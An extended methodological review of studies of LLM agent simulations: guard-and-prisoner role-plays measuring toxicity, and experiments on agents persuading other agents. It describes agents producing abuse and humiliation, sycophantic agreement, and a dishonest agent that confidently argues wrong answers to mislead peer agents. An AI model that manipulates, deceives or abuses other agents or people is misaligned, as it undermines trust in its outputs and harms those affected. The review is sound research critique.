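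The abusive guard's prompt includes an instruction not to hesitate to abuse or humiliate the prisoner, so high toxicity from that guard mainly shows that the model followed its instructions. The blank personas are more informative because their prompts specify no particular manner. Campedelli and colleagues found anti-social behaviour with these personas too, and Campedelli concludes in his institute's account that roles and hierarchy alone can trigger it.

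The experiment can't establish that hierarchy causes the toxicity, because every conversation has a hierarchy. Without a comparison group of equals, such as two prisoners sharing a cell, the measured toxicity could equally come from the prison setting, the guard's goal of preventing rebellion or the classifiers' false alarms. The blank pairing shows that a model can produce messages these classifiers flag without being told to be abusive, but not which part of the prompt is responsible.

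The prisoner's goal made very little difference. The share of toxic messages was 1.6 percentage points lower when the goal was yard time than when it was escape, with a 95% interval from about 3 points lower to zero. The preprint concludes that the prisoner's demands do not significantly influence abuse. However, the guard's prompt doesn't mention the prisoner's goal, so the guard learns of it only if the prisoner raises it. In Llama3's 177 valid conversations where the goal was escape, the prisoner asked to escape in only 16. The toxicity regression includes all 177, so for Llama3 it mostly compares guards who heard a request for yard time with guards who never heard about an escape. It therefore remains unclear whether guards become more abusive when a prisoner proposes an escape.

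Telling the agents that researchers might stop the conversation, or that it might become toxic, also had little effect on toxicity and none on harassment. This is limited evidence against warnings in general, because the oversight notice also says that the researchers want to replicate the "infamous" Stanford experiment. That could prompt a model to imitate Zimbardo's guards, which might offset any deterrent effect of the threat to stop the conversation. Giving some agents only the threat and others only the reference to Stanford would separate the two effects.

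Command-r was about as toxic as Llama3, while the share of toxic messages was 6.2 percentage points lower in Orca2's conversations than in Llama3's. The difference came from Orca2's guards, since its prisoners were not significantly less toxic. Orca2 was not always the least toxic model, however. For example, when both personas were blank and the prisoner wanted to escape, it produced more harassment than Command-r or Llama3 in some comparisons.

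Where toxicity persisted in a conversation, it usually stayed level or peaked in the first few turns and then declined. Toxicity escalated in only a minority of scenarios. Guards played by Llama3 and Command-r tended to be most hostile at the start. The guard speaks first, so any toxicity in its opening message cannot be a reaction to the prisoner. With Orca2, one agent's toxicity sometimes rose as the other's fell.

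### What the regression coefficients mean

The preprint estimates how each condition affects the share of toxic messages, using an ordinary least squares regression on all 993 valid conversations. The outcome is a fraction, so a coefficient of 0.253 means 25.3 percentage points. The last column converts each coefficient into messages per conversation.

| Condition | Coefficient | Standard error | Messages out of 19 |
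|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive guard, against blank | +0.253 | 0.006 | +4.8 |
| Respectful guard, against blank | −0.124 | 0.006 | −2.4 |
| Rebellious prisoner, against blank | +0.102 | 0.006 | +1.9 |
| Peaceful prisoner, against blank | +0.026 | 0.006 | +0.5 |
| Yard time, against escape | −0.016 | 0.008 | −0.3 |
| Orca2, against Llama3 | −0.062 | 0.010 | −1.2 |

The coefficient for the abusive guard represents an increase of 25 percentage points in the share of toxic messages, or about five more toxic messages in a conversation of 19. Both the preprint and the institute's account wrongly describe it as a 25% increase in toxicity.

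### Comparisons with blank personas that the design cannot support

The four persona coefficients have a more serious problem. Blank guards and blank prisoners met only each other, so every conversation with an abusive or respectful guard also has a rebellious or peaceful prisoner. If such a conversation is more toxic than the blank pairing, the data cannot be used to separate the effect of the guard's persona from the effect of the prisoner's.

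In the regression, each persona has a variable that is 1 when the persona is present and 0 when it is absent. The guard's two variables add up to 1 in every conversation with assigned personas and to 0 in every blank one, and so do the prisoner's two. Because the two sums are always equal (perfect collinearity), adding any number to both guard coefficients and subtracting it from both prisoner coefficients leaves every prediction unchanged.

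The following calculation, which is not in the preprint, shifts the published coefficients in this way by 2.6 and by 10.2 percentage points.

| Persona, against blank | Published | Shifted by 2.6 | Shifted by 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive guard | +25.3 | +27.9 | +35.5 |
| Respectful guard | −12.4 | −9.8 | −2.2 |
| Rebellious prisoner | +10.2 | +7.6 | 0 |
| Peaceful prisoner | +2.6 | 0 | −7.6 |

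All three columns fit the data equally well. In each, for instance, the share of toxic messages is 27.9 points higher with an abusive guard and a peaceful prisoner than with the blank pairing. But a peaceful prisoner slightly increases toxicity in the first column, has no effect in the second and reduces it in the third. No amount of data from these five pairings could show which column is right.

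Some statistical programs drop one of the variables when this happens. Others return the minimum-norm solution, which is the set of coefficients with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit equally well. In this regression, the two guard coefficients in that solution add up to the same number as the two prisoner coefficients. The published guard coefficients add up to 0.253 − 0.124 = 0.129 and the prisoner coefficients to 0.102 + 0.026 = 0.128, a difference within rounding error.

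The standard errors are consistent with this explanation. All four are 0.006, smaller than the 0.008 for the prisoner's goal. The goal divides the conversations roughly in half, but only about a fifth have blank personas, so a true comparison with that fifth should have larger standard errors than the comparison between goals.

Comparisons that don't involve a blank persona are still valid, because the shifts cancel out. An abusive guard raises the share of toxic messages by 25.3 + 12.4 = 37.7 percentage points compared with a respectful one, or about seven messages in a conversation. A rebellious prisoner raises it by 10.2 − 2.6 = 7.6 points compared with a peaceful one, or between one and two messages. Changing the guard's persona therefore affects the share about five times as much as changing the prisoner's, at least for these descriptions of the personas. Comparisons between whole pairings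 are also valid. Based on the coefficients, the share for the blank pairing is about 10 points higher than for a respectful guard with a peaceful prisoner and about 36 points lower than for an abusive guard with a rebellious prisoner.

The results don't support the preprint's suggestion that "an overly submissive attitude may fuel guard abuse". The preprint reports that a peaceful prisoner raises overall toxicity by about 2 points and the guard's own by 7, but both figures are comparisons with a blank prisoner, and the same problem affects the regression for the guard's messages. The descriptive results show only that an abusive guard is not noticeably less toxic towards a peaceful prisoner than towards a rebellious one. Submission therefore doesn't seem to protect the prisoner, but this doesn't show that it provokes the guard. Testing for provocation would require putting peaceful and blank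 prisoners with the same kind of guard.

The persuasion regression avoids the problem by treating each pairing as a single condition and comparing it with the blank pairing. The toxicity regression could do the same. In February 2026, the institute's account of the final version by Campedelli and colleagues still gave 25% for abusive guards and 12% for respectful ones, and it mentioned no correction.

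### Whether one agent's toxicity provoked the other's

An insult might provoke another insult, and a study of the average toxicity of whole conversations would miss this. The researchers looked for such reactions with a Granger causality test, which asks whether one series of numbers helps predict another. To test whether the guard provokes the prisoner, they first predict the prisoner's toxicity in each turn from its toxicity in the turn before. They then add the guard's toxicity in the previous turn:

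*Y*<sub>*t*</sub> = *a* + *bY*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *cX*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + error

Here *Y* is the prisoner's score, *X* is the guard's and *t* is the turn. If the guard's past scores don't help predict the prisoner's, *c* is zero. An F-test checks whether adding them reduces the prediction error by more than chance would explain. The researchers tested each conversation separately, in both directions and for toxicity, harassment and violence. At most 25% of the conversations in any group gave a significant result, and in most groups the proportion was much lower. The researchers concluded that there is no action-reaction mechanism between the agents.

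But a single conversation is too short for this test to detect much. The guard sends ten messages and the prisoner nine. Each prediction needs a previous turn, which leaves only eight or nine data points to estimate three coefficients. With nine points, the result is significant at the 5% level only if the other agent's past toxicity accounts for at least 50% of the variation that the agent's own past leaves unexplained. With eight, the threshold is 57%. A true partial correlation (the strength of the link after allowing for the agent's own past) of 0.5 would be a substantial reaction, but by a standard approximation the test would detect it in only about one conversation in five.

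Without any reaction, about 5% of conversations should give a significant result by chance, so a group with 25% looks more like one with a fairly strong reaction than one with none. But some groups are small, especially for Orca2, and with so many groups, a few will have high percentages by luck. Pooling the conversations in a single model would be far more informative than testing each one separately and counting the significant results.

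The tests of the guard's effect on the prisoner may also have used the wrong messages. The transcripts number the turns so that the guard's third message comes just before the prisoner's third. If the researchers lined up the scores by these numbers, they tested whether the guard's second message predicts the prisoner's third, and skipped the guard's third message, which the prisoner was answering. Tests of the prisoner's effect on the guard don't have this problem, because the guard's third message answers the prisoner's second.

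The regressions provide better evidence on the question, and this evidence suggests that the prisoner reacts to the guard. The preprint finds that the guard's persona significantly affects the prisoner's toxicity. When the outcome is the prisoner's average toxicity score, an abusive guard has the largest coefficient of all the conditions, including the prisoner's own rebellious persona. The prisoner never sees the guard's persona line, so the line can affect the prisoner only through the guard's messages.

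This comparison doesn't depend on the blank baseline either. Under the minimum-norm solution, if the abusive guard's coefficient is larger than the rebellious prisoner's, then the difference between abusive and respectful guards is also larger than the difference between rebellious and peaceful prisoners. So the guard's words appear to influence the prisoner's toxicity at least as much as the prisoner's own instructions do. Classifier error could explain some of this effect, since a prisoner who quotes an insult to object to it may score as toxic. But the effect is hard to reconcile with the claim that the agents don't react to each other, and some other simulations do find that toxicity spreads between agents.

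Both results can be right. The Granger test relies on changes from turn to turn, and an abusive guard who is equally hostile throughout provides few of them. The prisoner may adjust to the guard's general manner within a turn or two and then stay at the same level.

### Why successful conversations were less toxic

For all three models, conversations in which the prisoner got what it wanted were generally less toxic than the others. This doesn't show that civility persuades, because the guard's persona affects both outcomes. Respectful guards are polite and also more willing to grant requests.

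An invented example shows how large the resulting difference can be. Suppose there are 100 respectful guards, 70 of whom grant the request, and 100 abusive guards, 20 of whom grant it. Toxic messages make up 5% of each respectful guard's messages and 45% of each abusive guard's. Within each group, toxicity is unrelated to success. Yet the 90 successful conversations average 14% toxic messages, because most of them involve respectful guards, and the 110 unsuccessful ones average 34%.

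The preprint's breakdown by persona suggests that something similar happened. Abusive guards were more toxic and respectful guards less toxic whether or not the prisoner succeeded, and the guard's toxicity did not vary much with the outcome. Toxicity varied most in the blank pairing, particularly when the prisoner failed or never asked, and different persona lines cannot explain differences within that pairing. Some of these conversations evidently turned hostile without any instruction.

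Even in the blank pairing, the direction of cause and effect is unclear. Hostility may make the guard refuse, a refusal may make the prisoner hostile, or the two may be friendlier after they agree. The annotators recorded the turn in which each successful prisoner achieved its goal. Comparing toxicity before that turn with toxicity over the same number of turns in failed conversations would at least exclude any friendliness that follows an agreement.

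### A later prison simulation with newer models

The open models in the preprint are old and small by current standards. *Algorithmic Authority* (February 2026), a separate preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, reports a prison simulation with GPT-5.1, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The simulation has 960 combinations of persona and model, half of them guards and half prisoners. Each went through 36 episodes over 14 simulated days, for a total of 34,560 episodes.

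The personas were longer than those of Campedelli and colleagues. Each included scores for five general personality traits and for right-wing authoritarianism, which combines obedience to authority, support for punishing those who defy it and attachment to convention. In every episode, a prompt described a situation and asked the agent what it would do and say. For example, a guard might read that a prisoner who had mocked the rules the day before was refusing to stand for the morning count. The prompts asked the agents to stay in character and gave no instructions about how severe or aggressive to be.

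The main outcome is a severity score from 0 to 10. A neutral request such as "Please stand for count" scores 0 to 2, commands with implied consequences score 5 or 6, explicit threats score 7 or 8, and humiliation scores 9 or 10. Two research assistants, who did not know the model or the personality traits, rated a random 20% of the episodes. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then trained a classifier on the agreed ratings and used it to rate the other 80%. The classifier matched the human rating in 91.3% of a separate set of episodes. A similar check against human judgement would help with the toxicity scores in the guard and prisoner experiment.

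Guards scored much higher than prisoners with every model. The preprint expresses the gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the groups' typical standard deviation.

| Model | Guards' average | Prisoners' average | Reported *d* | *d* recalculated from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 6.84 | 3.12 | 2.89 | 3.4 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 5.92 | 3.01 | 2.34 | 3.0 |
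| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.71 | 3.18 | 2.76 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.09 | 2.97 | 3.12 | 3.8 |

The last column is calculated from the averages and standard deviations in *Algorithmic Authority*, and none of its values matches the reported one. The reported effects are smaller than the calculated ones, so the mismatch doesn't exaggerate the result, but some of the published numbers are wrong. The preprint shows other signs of carelessness. Its methods section attributes 42% of one difference between Claude and the other models to Claude's narrower range of scores, while its results section attributes 26%. Several entries in its reference list have placeholders instead of identifiers. It also dates the collection of Gemini 3 Pro's responses to September 2025, although Google did not release that model until November.

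Even if all the numbers were right, the gap between guards and prisoners would not measure how cruel the guard role makes a model. The researchers developed the scale for guards and then applied it to prisoners as well. A prisoner can't threaten to withdraw yard privileges or put someone in isolation, so many of the actions that earn high scores are available only to guards. The example prompts also present different situations, since the guard's describes open defiance in front of other prisoners, while the prisoner's describes a guard approaching with an aggressive posture. Calling a prisoner only by number counts as dehumanizing language, but the guard's example prompt identifies the prisoner only as "Prisoner #417", so a guard agent could raise its score by using the only name it was given.

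Comparing guards only with other guards avoids applying a guard scale to prisoners. With all four models, guards with more authoritarian personas were more severe. An increase of one standard deviation in authoritarianism was associated with a rise in severity of 0.45 to 0.51 standard deviations for three of the models and 0.29 for Claude. The most authoritarian quarter of guards first reached a score of 7 after a median of 4.1 simulated days, compared with 7.9 for the least authoritarian quarter. Like the abusive guards, these guards were partly following instructions, since an authoritarian persona's description can include the view that deviance "should be punished firmly".

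The prisoners may also have reacted to harsh treatment by the guards. *Algorithmic Authority* reports that each additional point of guard severity multiplied the odds that a prisoner would comply by 0.87. From the average compliance rate of 69%, one more point would lower compliance to about 66%, and five more points to about 53%. However, the prisoner's example prompt describes the guard's behaviour in words the researchers wrote, and the preprint does not make clear how the severity of a particular guard's response reached a particular prisoner.

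## Other simulations of agents persuading agents

In the guard and prisoner experiment, persuasion meant that the guard granted a request. Other simulations count a change in an agent's reported beliefs, votes or decisions as persuasion. These changes don't always occur together. An agent may announce a new opinion but vote as before, or its answers may shift without any of its messages mentioning a change of mind.

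An agent can also change position for reasons that have little to do with the argument it read. It may tend to agree with whatever is in its prompt, the underlying model may already have been biased toward the new position, or the question's wording may make a "yes" more likely. Most of the studies rule out only one or two of these explanations.

### A yes or no after a single argument

Breum, Egdal and colleagues (2023), in *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, had one model, Llama-2-70B-chat, play both a Convincer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic opens with the line "Climate change is a hoax". The Convincer, whose prompt gives it one chance to change the Skeptic's mind, writes an argument, and the Skeptic replies. The Convincer then asks whether the Skeptic is convinced that climate change is real and caused by humans, and tells it to begin its answer with "Yes", which counts as persuasion,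 or "No".

The researchers wrote ten versions of the Convincer's prompt. The baseline gave no advice on how to argue, and each of the others asked for one kind of social content, such as factual knowledge, trust, emotional support, status (appreciation or admiration) or conflict. They also wrote three versions of the Skeptic, from one that was "not entirely sure" about climate change to one that was hard to convince. They ran 100 dialogues for each combination, or 3,000 in all.

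With the moderately stubborn Skeptic, only arguments that conveyed trust or support succeeded more than half the time. Status came next at about 40%, followed by knowledge. Appeals to conflict and to a shared group identity did worse than the baseline. The success rate fell by 48% on average between the soft and the moderate Skeptic, and by 73% between the moderate and the hard one. These falls must be relative, since they add up to more than 100 percentage points. With falls of this size, a kind of argument that persuaded 80% of soft Skeptics would persuade about 42% of moderate ones and 11% of hard ones.

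To find out whether people would rank the arguments in the same way, Breum and colleagues showed pairs of them to paid workers, who chose the more convincing one. They turned 2,016 of these choices into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each kind of argument a strength *p* and estimates the probability that kind *i* beats kind *j* as

*p*<sub>*i*</sub>/(*p*<sub>*i*</sub> + *p*<sub>*j*</sub>)

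A kind with strength 3 should therefore beat one with strength 1 in 75% of pairs. Apart from the baseline, the workers preferred the same four kinds that worked best on the Skeptic: knowledge, trust, status and support. But they put knowledge far ahead of the rest, whereas the Skeptic responded more to trust and support. Humour also ranked lower with the workers than with the Skeptic. The workers saw only arguments that had persuaded the Skeptic. They judged which was more convincing but did not report whether their own views changed.

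The paper also has a chart of odds ratios that a reader could easily mistake for a result of the simulation. They come from a 2022 study by Monti and colleagues, which compared Reddit comments that changed someone's opinion with comments that did not. Pointing out similarities between two people's views was among the more persuasive strategies on Reddit but did little to move the Skeptic.

The model and the final question are the same for all ten Convincers, so neither can explain why trust works better than conflict. Argument length might explain the difference, because the more persuasive kinds of argument were also longer. The overall success rate is harder to interpret, because some of the yeses may come from the model dropping its role as the Skeptic. Llama 2 presumably learned from its training data that climate change is real. Having the Convincer try to persuade a believer that climate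 change is a hoax would show how much this affects the success rate.

### Opinions that drift over many debates

*Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by having agents debate a question with no factual answer, whether the Ship of Theseus is still the same ship once someone has replaced all its parts. The study appeared in *EPJ Data Science*, and two earlier manuscripts give more detail.

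Each simulation has 140 agents, all running either Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B. Every agent holds an opinion about a statement, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In some simulations the statement is that the ship is the same, and in others that it is different. At each step the program picks two agents at random. One, the Opponent, argues for its own opinion. The other, the Discussant, accepts, rejects or ignores the argument, and its opinion moves by at most one point.

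In their revised manuscript, Cau and colleagues report ten runs of each version, starting with opinions spread evenly over the scale. The agents' opinions always gathered around one or two points on the scale. With Mistral, the agents came to agree with whichever statement they were given, that the ship was the same or that it was different. With Llama, they came to agree that it was the same, but mildly disagreed that it was different.

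The two models' results seem to need different explanations. The Mistral agents reached opposite conclusions about the ship depending on the statement. A tendency to agree with the statement can explain this, but a fixed belief about ships can't. The Llama agents leaned towards "the same ship" in both cases, perhaps because the model already favoured that answer.

The title's claim that this is not sycophancy is based on which arguments the Discussants accepted. They accepted an argument more often the further the Opponent's opinion lay above their own on the scale. A Discussant at 3, for instance, was more likely to accept an argument from an agent at 5 than from one at 1, though both are two points away. If Discussants simply gave in to whoever was speaking, they would accept every opinion equally often. The result also contradicts bounded confidence, a common assumption in opinion models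 that people listen only to views close to their own. The agents therefore tended to agree with the statement in the prompt rather than with the speaker, but this is still a response to how the researchers put the question, and doesn't show that the arguments were good.

One set of simulations shows especially clearly that peer persuasion alone doesn't explain why the agents changed their opinions. In the first preprint, *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau and colleagues started some populations with 101 agents who strongly disagreed with a statement, 20 who disagreed and 19 who mildly disagreed. The Mistral agents still ended up mostly agreeing with it. The first agents to become neutral can't have been moving towards another agent's opinion, because every other agent disagreed with the statement.

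The study's interpretation also changed between versions. The February 2025 preprint called sycophancy a main characteristic of the agents and reported agreement with both statements for both models when opinions started evenly spread. The revised manuscript includes the Llama exception and adds a comparison with agents that move at random, whose opinions stayed evenly spread. That comparison rules out chance as the explanation, but not a built-in preference for agreeing.

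The published abstract adds that logical fallacies helped to change opinions. In the preprint, the figures for the evenly spread populations are 72% to 75% for Llama and 45% for Mistral in one version of the debate. However, the preprint describes these percentages both as the share of fallacious arguments that changed an opinion and as the share of opinion changes that followed a fallacious argument. If the first description is correct, Llama's figure is weak evidence by itself that fallacies helped, because Llama agents accepted most arguments of any kind. Measuring the effect of a fallacy requires comparing its success rate with that of a sound argument for the same opinion.

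### A changed vote

*ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026) simulated an election, which gives a more definite outcome than a reported opinion. Two candidates and 16 voters posted, replied and liked over several days on a social network modelled on X, and each voter could vote or abstain at the end of each day. The voters used eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. Every voter and candidate had random political views and personality traits, but the two candidates' profiles had to be nearly opposite. Another agent, always Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote news events, including scandals about the leading candidate on days 4 and 8.

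Bao ran 11 simulations in two overlapping groups of six. In the first group, the voters' profiles stayed the same while three models took turns as candidates. Gemini 2.5 Flash won all four of its elections, GPT-4.1 mini won two of four and Claude 3.5 Haiku won none. In the second group, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini faced each other with new random profiles each time. They won two elections each and tied the other two.

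Bao suggests that Gemini's greater ability contributed to its success, but acknowledges that the sample is too small to rule out chance. If every election in the first group were a coin toss, one of the three models would still win all four of its elections 19% of the time. Gemini showed no advantage in the second group. The models also ran at temperature zero, where they always choose the most probable next word, so these few runs reveal little about how much the outcome would vary.

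The simulations produced 43,037 posts and comments. A separate model labeled the persuasion techniques in them, applying 125,254 labels, or about three per message. Appeals to credibility were the most common technique. The labels mark attempts at persuasion, whether or not they succeeded, and Bao notes that a model's total mostly reflects how active it was.

It is also unclear who persuaded the voters. They read messages from both candidates and from each other, as well as the news and their own diaries. In some simulations they became preoccupied with "ink", apparently meaning signed policy documents, and "no ink, no vote" became a slogan. A candidate could win or lose because of a demand like this even if its opponent did nothing to create it. Recording how each voter would have voted before the campaign, and again after a campaign without candidates' posts, would help separate the candidates'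 influence from other influences.

### A changed answer or decision

When a question has a correct answer, researchers can tell whether a change of position made the group more or less accurate. In *When collaboration fails* (*Scientific Reports*, 2026), Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues added one dishonest agent to groups debating such questions. The agent argued coherently and confidently for a wrong answer, without any technical trick to control the other agents. It reduced the groups' accuracy by 10% to 40% and raised their rate of agreement on a wrong answer by more than 30%, though it is unclear from the abstract whether these are relative changes or percentage points.

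Two techniques that usually improve a model's answers made the attack stronger: generating several arguments and using the best, and looking up documents to add to the prompt. The documents made flawed arguments seem more credible, even when the documents were poor. Adding more agents or more rounds of debate did not reliably protect the group, and neither did simple warnings in the prompt.

Honest agents can also talk each other out of a correct answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that accuracy can fall during a debate even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones, because agents often accept a peer's flawed reasoning instead of challenging it. The damage from dishonesty is therefore how much worse a group does with a dishonest agent than an otherwise identical group does when that agent is honest. A third group, in which the agent is honest but mistaken, would show whether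 the dishonest strategy does more harm than an ordinary error.

*A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* measures persuasion by counting how often models credit each other for a change of verdict. Three models diagnose plant diseases from images and debate their verdicts, and a model that changes its verdict cites the peer whose reasoning led it to do so. Qwen-VL credited GPT-4.1 with 882 changes, while GPT-4.1 credited Qwen-VL with only 145. Qwen-VL also credited Grok 4.20 with 324 changes. Grok 4.20 revised its own verdict in only 1.3% of cases, though it was among the less accurate models. The counts depend on how often each pair disagreed, and the reason a model gives for a change isn't necessarily the cause.

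In other studies, the outcome is a decision about what to do. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, a team leader discussed a problem with a misleading adviser and then accepted or rejected the wrong solution. In *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2025), agents discussed whether to give an item full, partial or no funding. Their decisions reflected caution about spending, ethical concerns and a tendency to seek consensus. An agent that moves from full to partial funding after a conversation may therefore be acting on its own caution as much as on its partner's argument.

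### Belief scores in a network

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tracks beliefs in much finer steps. It covers 4,400 runs with four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each run concerns one of 55 policy statements, such as "All recreational drugs should be decriminalized." The agents are linked in one of five networks of 18 to 42 members. These networks copy who follows whom among real Twitter users. In some runs, one persuader argues for the statement. In the others, one persuader argues for it and another argues against it. The rest are ordinary agents that read, post, like and share for ten rounds.

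After each round, the program shows every ordinary agent the statement, its current feed and seven answers, from A (strongly disagree) to G (strongly agree). It doesn't wait for the agent to write an answer. It reads the probability that the model assigns to each of the seven letters and rescales these to add up to 1. The belief score is their weighted average,

*b* = (0*p*<sub>A</sub> + 1*p*<sub>B</sub> + 2*p*<sub>C</sub> + 3*p*<sub>D</sub> + 4*p*<sub>E</sub> + 5*p*<sub>F</sub> + 6*p*<sub>G</sub>)/6

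which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a model gives 10% to D (neutral), 30% to E, 40% to F and 20% to G. Its score is (0.3 + 1.2 + 2.0 + 1.2)/6, or about 0.78. The score can rise even if the most probable answer stays the same, so it registers changes that a yes-or-no question would miss. On the other hand, an agent torn equally between A and G scores 0.5, just like one that is certain of being neutral.

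#### Tracing who influenced whom

To trace influence, the program has the persuaders post first in each round. It then freezes the posts, so that all the other agents respond to the same material and can't influence each other until the next round. A log records who wrote each post, who saw it and how it reached them. A post that comes straight from a persuader counts as a direct exposure. A post from another agent counts as a peer exposure if it passes on the persuader's position and that agent currently leans to the persuader's side.

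A linear regression then estimates how much an agent's score changes in a round for each additional exposure of each kind. With two persuaders, each additional direct exposure to the supporter is associated with a rise of 0.0025 to 0.0055, depending on the model, and each additional direct exposure to the opponent with a fall of 0.0037 to 0.0069. An agent saw about 50 direct posts from each side over ten rounds. By the paper's estimate, the supporter's posts add up to a rise of 0.16 to 0.26 and the opponent's to a fall of 0.22 to 0.32.

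These effects had the same direction in all four models and all 11 policy areas, and after adjusting for agent, round, network, topic and previous belief. Peer exposures had smaller and less stable effects. Exposures that passed on the opponent's position had significant effects for every model in the basic analysis, but not after adjusting for network and topic alone. The effects became significant again when the analysis also adjusted for the agent's previous belief.

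Agents were not randomly assigned to see particular posts, and they could change what they saw by following others. An agent already moving towards one side might follow that side's supporters and so see more of their posts. *Belief Cascades* therefore treats the coefficients as associations. Randomly hiding some of a persuader's posts from some agents would test whether the posts cause agents to move towards a side.

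With one persuader, 69% to 83% of agents on average raised their score by at least 0.10 in four of the five networks, but seeing more of the persuader's posts hardly predicted a larger rise. No coefficient exceeded 0.0009 in size, and some were positive and others negative.

Part of the rise might come from how the agents' initial beliefs are set. The program gives each agent an initial belief between 0.1 and 0.9 according to how closely the network links it to the persuader, then turns this number into a persona. Any value below 0.3 becomes "no strong opinion yet". But the belief question places a neutral answer at 0.5, so an agent assigned 0.2 that played its persona would score 0.5 before reading any posts. The paper mentions a belief check before the first round but also calls the assigned numbers the round-0 beliefs. If the rises are measured from the assigned numbers, they overstate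 persuasion. Runs without a persuader would show how much the scores change on their own.

#### What the shape of the network changes

The densest network has 65% of the possible links between agents, and the others have 10% to 26%. The table shows the share of agents whose score rose by at least 0.10.

| Model | One persuader, dense network | One persuader, other networks | Two persuaders, dense network | Two persuaders, other networks |
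|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22% | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 83% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 70% | 49% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 69% | 68% | 55% |

Dense networks tend to have fewer rises when there is one persuader and more when there are two. *Belief Cascades* suggests that a lone persuader has less influence in a dense network because agents also hear from many others, while with two persuaders the links reinforce whichever side takes the lead.

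Starting beliefs could explain the first half of this pattern more simply. With one persuader, almost everyone in the dense network is close to the persuader, so nearly all agents begin by agreeing somewhat or strongly and have little room to rise. With two persuaders, the starting beliefs centre on 0.5 and this limit disappears. Assigning starting beliefs at random, which the paper leaves to future work, would remove this confound. The study also has only one dense network, so the effect of density can't be separated from the effects of that network's other features. Testing artificial networks that differ only in density would solve this problem.

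A second persuader also did more than cancel out the first. With GPT-4o, the share of agents that ended up opposing the statement rose from 4.5% to 25.5%, and 57.8% of agents started neutral and then swung back and forth. Only 0.18% of the agents' messages announced a reversal and 12.4% a softening of their view, so a researcher who relied on the transcripts alone would have missed much of the change in opinion.

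### What else could change an agent's position

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* includes a test of whether agents respond to what they read. In 32 runs, the persuader's opening post took either its original position or the opposite one, and everything else stayed the same. With two persuaders, GPT-4.1's average change between the first and last round was +0.093 with the original position and −0.141 with the opposite one. GPT-4o's went from +0.043 to −0.085. With one persuader, GPT-4.1's change also reversed, but GPT-4o's only fell from +0.056 to +0.008. The paper attributes this exception to a strong prior, meaning a view the model holds before the conversation starts.

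This test shows that the position taken in the posts matters, but not that the reasons do, because an agent that merely echoed its feed would reverse too. Testing whether the reasons matter requires two versions of each message, with the same position and length but good reasons in one and bad reasons in the other. To catch careless workers, Breum and colleagues wrote arguments that resembled the baseline ones but were plainly weak or invalid. Trying these on the Skeptic would have directly tested whether the quality of an argument affects its response, but they did not do this.

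Even when an agent hears good reasons, it is hard to tell whether the reasons or social pressure changed its mind. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues studied an agent that makes a final decision after hearing from its peers. They varied the number of dishonest peers, the peers' relative intelligence, and the length and style of their arguments. If an agent gives in when a second peer repeats what the first one said, it has responded to the number of peers who agree, since it has heard no new reason.

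*Belief Cascades* measures the model's prior on all 55 statements by asking it the same question without a persona, a feed or a conversation. The agents' average scores ended close to this prior when there were two persuaders, but moved away from it towards the persuader when there was only one. An observer who saw only the final scores of a two-sided debate might mistake the model's default view for the effect of the winning side's persuasion. Priors can also affect how persuasive a model is. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* measured models' beliefs before debates on subjective questions and found that the models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed.

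Researchers can detect a tendency to agree by reversing the statement and checking whether the agents agree with both versions, as Mistral's did about the ship. But reversing the statement also changes what the agents discuss. To isolate the effect of the final question, researchers would keep the conversation the same and vary only the question's wording. For instance, they could ask the Skeptic whether it still doubts climate change, so that a yes means it has not changed its mind. *Belief Cascades* uses the same question throughout, which makes the rounds comparable but doesn't show whether another wording would give different scores.

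The rest of the prompt can matter just as much. In the engineering study, whether the leader accepted the wrong solution depended strongly on its instructions, the task, and the number, order and even names of the agents. The leader's standard prompt also included a warning about misleading advice, so its resistance may not carry over to a leader that expects honest help.

| Explanation for the change | Control that would test it | Where researchers used it |
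|---|---|---|
| The agent responded to the reasons | Same position and length, better or worse reasons | In part by Ko and colleagues, who varied length and style |
| The agent tends to agree | Reverse the statement | Cau and colleagues |
| The model already held the view | Ask without persona or conversation | *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* |
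| The prompt invited the answer | Same conversation, different instructions or questions | In part by *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* |

### Why the numbers cannot be pooled

A meta-analysis, which combines results from several studies into one average, would not work here because these studies do not estimate roughly the same effect. The guard and prisoner experiment reports odds ratios for a granted request, *Belief Cascades* reports shifts on a scale from 0 to 1, and *ElecTwit* reports the number of elections won.

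Converting the results to a common unit would require knowing how the scores were distributed at the start, because an average shift can't be turned into an odds ratio without that. *Belief Cascades* counts an agent as supporting a statement once its score reaches 0.60. Suppose every agent in one network moves from 0.55 to 0.65, and every agent in another moves from 0.70 to 0.80. The average shift is 0.10 in both, but everyone in the first network becomes a supporter, while everyone in the second already was one.

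Counting only election wins and losses discards even more information. With 16 voters, results of 9 to 7 and 16 to 0 both count as one win. Gemini's four wins and no losses also give odds of 4/0, which have no finite value. A win rate also depends on the opponent, so a model that always beats Claude 3.5 Haiku might lose every election against a better campaigner.

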